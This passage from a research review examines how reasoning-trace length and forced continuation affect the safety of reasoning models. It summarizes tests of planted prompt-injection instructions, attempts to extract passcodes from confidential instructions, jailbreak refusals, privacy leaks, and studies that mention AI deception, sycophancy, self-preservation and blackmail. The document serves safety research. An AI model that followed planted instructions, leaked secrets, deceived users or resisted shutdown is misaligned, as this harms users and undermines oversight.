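Safety also did not consistently rise or fall with trace length. The 70-billion-parameter model gave safe responses to 99.7% of StrongReject requests with no trace, 55.3% with a natural trace and 86.9% with a forced one. The rate was also 99.7% with a short ready-made trace containing a remark that the model can answer without much thought.

Skipping the trace scores as safer partly because an empty trace can't contain anything harmful, but the answers must have become safer too. Across the R1 models, 36.5% of answers to StrongReject requests were unsafe after natural reasoning, judged without the trace. With no trace, at most 4.8% of responses were unsafe in any of the six models. Reasoning about harmful requests therefore seems to have led these models to comply with some they would otherwise have refused, and forced continuation reversed only part of that effect.

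### Planted instructions, secrets and altered images

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varied the length of the trace from 100 to 16,000 tokens in 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They ran three tests and scored the final answers:

- **Planted instructions.** Each of 500 prompts contained a task, some data to use, and an unrelated instruction hidden in the data. The score was the share of hidden instructions that the model ignored. For QwQ-32B, it rose from about 35% at 100 tokens to about 75% at 16,000.
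- **Secrets.** In 570 prompts, a user tried to extract a passcode from the model's confidential instructions. QwQ-32B kept the passcode out of its answer about 60% of the time at 100 tokens and 80% at 16,000.
- **Harmful requests.** Another model judged whether each answer to 450 requests was a refusal. The refusal rate barely changed with length. Qwen3-8B, for example, stayed at around 70% throughout.

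In the first two tests, the prompt stated the rule the model had to follow, such as ignoring any instructions in the data. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to this, since a longer trace gives the model more chance to notice and apply the rule. The harmful requests came with no such rule. The gains are therefore better evidence of how well the model follows instructions than of what it is inclined to do without them.

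They are also weak evidence about forced continuation, because the researchers fixed the exact length of each trace, which mixes forcing with truncation. The researchers probably cut almost every trace short at 100 tokens and forced almost every one to continue at 16,000. The sweep has no setting in which the model stops by itself. Much of QwQ-32B's 40-point gain could come from letting it finish its normal reasoning, which requires no forcing.

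The researchers also used a repetition penalty of 1.15, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. In the usual implementation, a used token's logit is divided by 1.15 if positive and multiplied by 1.15 if negative. A logit of 10 falls to 8.7, which makes the token about 3.7 times less likely relative to an unused one. The penalty discourages the loops that forced continuation can cause, but after thousands of tokens it applies to most ordinary words. The end-of-thinking token is not penalised, because the experimenter keeps it out of the trace. The model may therefore generate that token more often as the trace grows, and receive more cues. The longest traces may differ considerably from those that forcing alone would produce.

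*GET RICH OR DIE SCALING* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) also set exact reasoning lengths, using budget forcing on InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a reasoning model that accepts images. The model chose labels for 200 pictures with small changes designed to mislead image models. The researchers repeated the test 30 times and averaged the results.

More reasoning tokens significantly improved accuracy only after the model's image encoder, the part that converts a picture into numbers, had been retrained to withstand adversarial changes to the picture. Given a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens. The original model mentioned the snout four times, concluded that it was absent, and chose the wrong label. Extra reasoning is of little use if the encoder has already lost the relevant detail. The test measures classification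 accuracy under attack, so it doesn't show how forcing affects refusals.

### Why the refusal results differ

Forced continuation greatly increased the share of safe responses on StrongReject, but Wu and colleagues found that refusals barely changed with trace length. The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, because both studies tested the distilled R1 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On StrongReject, forcing raised the safe share by 30.4 percentage points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 25.9 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

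Jiang and colleagues compared forced traces with natural ones, while the sweep compared forced traces with truncated ones. This difference doesn't reconcile the results either. In the StrongReject data, safety is highest with little or no reasoning, lower with forced reasoning, and lowest at natural length. A sweep from 100 to 16,000 tokens should therefore have shown safety falling and then partly recovering, but it stayed nearly flat.

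The type of request probably explains part of the difference. On WildJailbreak, the same two models gained only 2.8 and 1.6 points, so the difference between the studies comes mainly from StrongReject. Wu and colleagues used requests from 45 categories, ranging from malware to personal insults, and suggest that many are too ambiguous for longer reasoning to resolve. Forcing a model to keep reasoning may help mainly when it has overlooked that a request is clearly forbidden, much as it helped with slips in school mathematics.

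The scoring method probably also contributes, because Wu and colleagues judged only the final answer here. If some of the StrongReject gain came from a judge reading long traces full of cautious text, judging only the answers would reduce that gain. Researchers could check this by rerunning the two shared models on StrongReject, with and without forcing, and scoring only the answers.

Research on when models decide to refuse gives some support to both results. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the beginning of the trace strongly indicates whether the model will refuse, and that passages of apparent deliberation have little influence on the outcome. If so, text added at the end should rarely change the outcome. But in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), fixing one trace made the outcome much less variable in four open models, so the outcome must depend partly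 on the trace and not only on the prompt. A refusal can be predictable from the start without being certain, so added reasoning could still change the outcome in some cases.

### How length alone raises a failure rate

Wu and colleagues also scored the traces separately from the answers, to find out what happens when an attacker can read them. A trace failed if it contained any forbidden text, regardless of the model's answer. Robustness fell with length in all three tests. On planted instructions, a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000, and its score on the passcode test fell by about 60 points. On harmful requests, models' scores fell by 20 to 40 points.

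This rule has the same flaw as flagging any statement of self-preservation in a trace: failures rise with length even if the model's behaviour stays the same. If every token has the same small probability $p$ of being forbidden, the probability that a trace of $L$ tokens fails is

$$P(\text{fail}) = 1 - (1-p)^L$$

With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per token, the failure rate rises as follows.

| Tokens in the trace | Traces that fail |
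|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 16,000 | 79.8% |

The risk of failure per token isn't constant in real traces. For the 14-billion-parameter model, a 10% failure rate at 100 tokens implies an average risk of about 1 in 950 per token, while an 80% failure rate at 16,000 tokens implies about 1 in 10,000. The model may write most of the forbidden text early, when it first goes through the prompt, or some prompts may lead to it quickly and others hardly ever. In either case, a failed trace stays failed when it is extended, so the failure rate can't fall as the same traces get longer.

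A better measure is the risk in each stretch of the trace. For example, a researcher could take the traces that have not failed by 5,000 tokens and measure the share that fail in the next 1,000. If forced traces failed more often in that stretch than natural traces on the same prompts, forcing would be adding risk beyond the effect of length.

The rule also ignores context, so a trace fails even if the model notes the answer to a planted question and then decides to leave it out. Wu and colleagues accept that such a failure matters little for planted instructions, since the attacker usually wants to change the final output. However, a trace that the attacker can read is a real leak if it contains a passcode or dangerous instructions.

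When a model can act while it reasons, it also makes sense to count every unsafe action, because a careful final answer can't undo one. In a simulated test, Wu and colleagues let models call software tools from inside the trace. Phi-4-reasoning avoided every unsafe call at a budget of 100 tokens, but its score for avoiding them fell to about 87% at 8,000 tokens. The lower score doesn't show that longer reasoning made the model more likely to make an unsafe call at any given moment.

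### Privacy

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) used forced continuation to test whether models protect personal data. The researchers gave three models a fictional user's profile and asked for one item from it, such as the user's age, during a task such as booking a restaurant. The model had to share the item if the task required it and withhold it otherwise. Natural traces averaged 350 tokens, and the researchers forced traces to exactly 175, 350, 700 or 1,050 tokens. When a model tried to stop early, they inserted "Wait,", "But, wait," or "Oh, wait", chosen at random.

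These results are easier to interpret than those from the sweep up to 16,000 tokens because the average natural trace length is known, so most traces at 700 and 1,050 tokens must have been forced. Answers protected private data better with each increase in length, with an average gain of 9.85 percentage points between 175 and 1,050 tokens. Over the same range, the share of traces that used at least one private item rose by 12.35 points, so whether the longer runs look safer depends on whether the answers or the traces are scored.

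Two of the three models also withheld more of the data that they should have shared. The proportion of appropriate items they provided fell by 7.8 points in the 14-billion-parameter model and by 3.5 points in the 70-billion-parameter one, both distilled from R1. It hardly changed in QwQ-32B. The two distilled models became less willing to share data of any kind, which better judgement alone would not explain. Green and colleagues think that cues such as "But, wait," lead models to reconsider a decision to share.

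The gains on StrongReject could partly reflect a general tendency to refuse more requests. Jiang and colleagues applied forced continuation to harmful requests but not to harmless ones that sound suspicious, so their results can't show whether the models became better at telling the two apart. This is plausible because *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found that many defences for reasoning models make them refuse more overall, often including harmless requests.

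### Cues that mention safety

If a cue can make a model more cautious, its wording should matter. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, using open models that reason about images and text. Their method, SafeThink, scores each reasoning step with a separate safety model. When a step scores below a threshold, SafeThink rejects it, inserts a short phrase, and samples a replacement.

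Adding "Wait, think safely" raised the safety scores of the following steps above the threshold, but adding "Wait, think again" did not. With the safety phrase, two samples were enough to get a step above the threshold, whereas even the safest of 20 samples without a phrase stayed below it.

With the safety phrase, SafeThink cut the success rate of attacks on one model, LlamaV-o1, from 63.3% to 5.7%. An attack counted as successful if any of three responses contained harmful content in its trace or answer. Intervening in the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough. Average response times rose by less than a second, so the improvement doesn't seem to have required much longer reasoning.

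This is good evidence that the content of an insertion affects safety, but it doesn't show how much the wording of a cue changes refusal rates. Ghosal and colleagues compared phrases using the safety model's scores, and chose one partly for its high score. They report attack success for the full method with that phrase, but not with "Wait, think again". In addition, SafeThink inserts text when a step looks unsafe, whereas forced continuation inserts it when the model tries to stop.

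The weak effect of "Wait, think again" fits the small gains on WildJailbreak, where most models changed little after a plain "Wait". Both tests used prompts designed to get round safety training. However, skipping the trace was much less effective in the models that take images, where it lowered the average success rate of attacks from 44.0% to 31.1%. The near-perfect scores on StrongReject therefore don't carry over to every model and attack.

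Researchers measuring the effect of length should therefore avoid cues that mention safety. Even "Wait" should be compared with no cue, which none of these studies did for harmful requests.

### Behaviours without a forced-continuation test

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used forced continuation to test deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation, cooperation or moral choice. Researchers have studied most of these behaviours in reasoning whose length varied for other reasons. The closest forced test of honesty is the one on factual questions, where a distilled model began to decline questions it had been answering wrongly, but this tests whether a model admits ignorance, not whether it lies.

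**Honesty and deception.** In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as losing a pay rise by crediting a colleague's work. They told open models to deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences before choosing an option. Reasoning made models more likely to choose the honest option, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to choose honesty, but the effort setting made a negligible difference. The models recommended an option, so the test doesn't show how often they would deceive someone themselves.

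Yuan and colleagues also found that deceptive choices were less stable than honest ones. Models more often abandoned a deceptive choice when the researchers reworded the question, sampled a new response or added random noise to the model's internal activations. This would make the results of a forced test harder to interpret. Suppose 20% of choices are deceptive, and a cue to continue reasoning flips 40% of those but only 5% of the honest ones. The deceptive share falls to $0.20 \times 0.60 + 0.80 \times 0.05 = 16\%$, but random noise could have the same effect. To show that the added reasoning was responsible, a researcher would need to compare the cue's effect with that of a disturbance that adds no reasoning.

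*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested whether models recognise unanswerable questions. It truncated the traces of s1.1, a successor to s1, at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With higher limits, the model answered more questions correctly, but its ability to recognise unanswerable ones stayed the same on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

**Sycophancy.** *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared sycophancy with natural trace length in models that handle images as well as text. The correlation was weak, and its sign varied between models and types of pressure, so natural length doesn't reliably predict sycophancy. This result doesn't rule out an effect from a cue that casts doubt on the model's first answer.

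The evidence on how reasoning length affects self-preservation, including the fall in Claude Sonnet 4's score on the Survival Instinct questions, comes from experiments that set the reasoning budget in the prompt. In the blackmail experiments, the researchers inserted doubts partway through the reasoning, not at the point where the model tried to stop.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less than models without reasoning from the same developers. In repeated games where players could contribute to a shared pot, groups with more reasoning models also earned less. The two kinds of model also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning length.

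**Moral choice.** *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) cut off moral reasoning at 512 tokens, and OLMo-3-Instruct finished only 8% of its traces within that limit. Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens on 16 scenarios changed the decision in four of them, not always in the same direction. The experiment did not force any traces to continue, but it shows that a truncated trace can give a different moral decision from a longer one.

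*HarvestBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents would give something up to avoid driving over animals. Raising a model's reasoning setting reduced the number of animals killed only when the prompt also included a moral instruction. Even then, doubling the amount of reasoning often had little effect until the amount passed some threshold, and Claude Opus 4.8 killed about the same number of animals at every setting. A test of moral choice under forced continuation would need several reasoning lengths, because two could easily fall on the same side of the threshold, and would need to run each length with and without the moral instruction.
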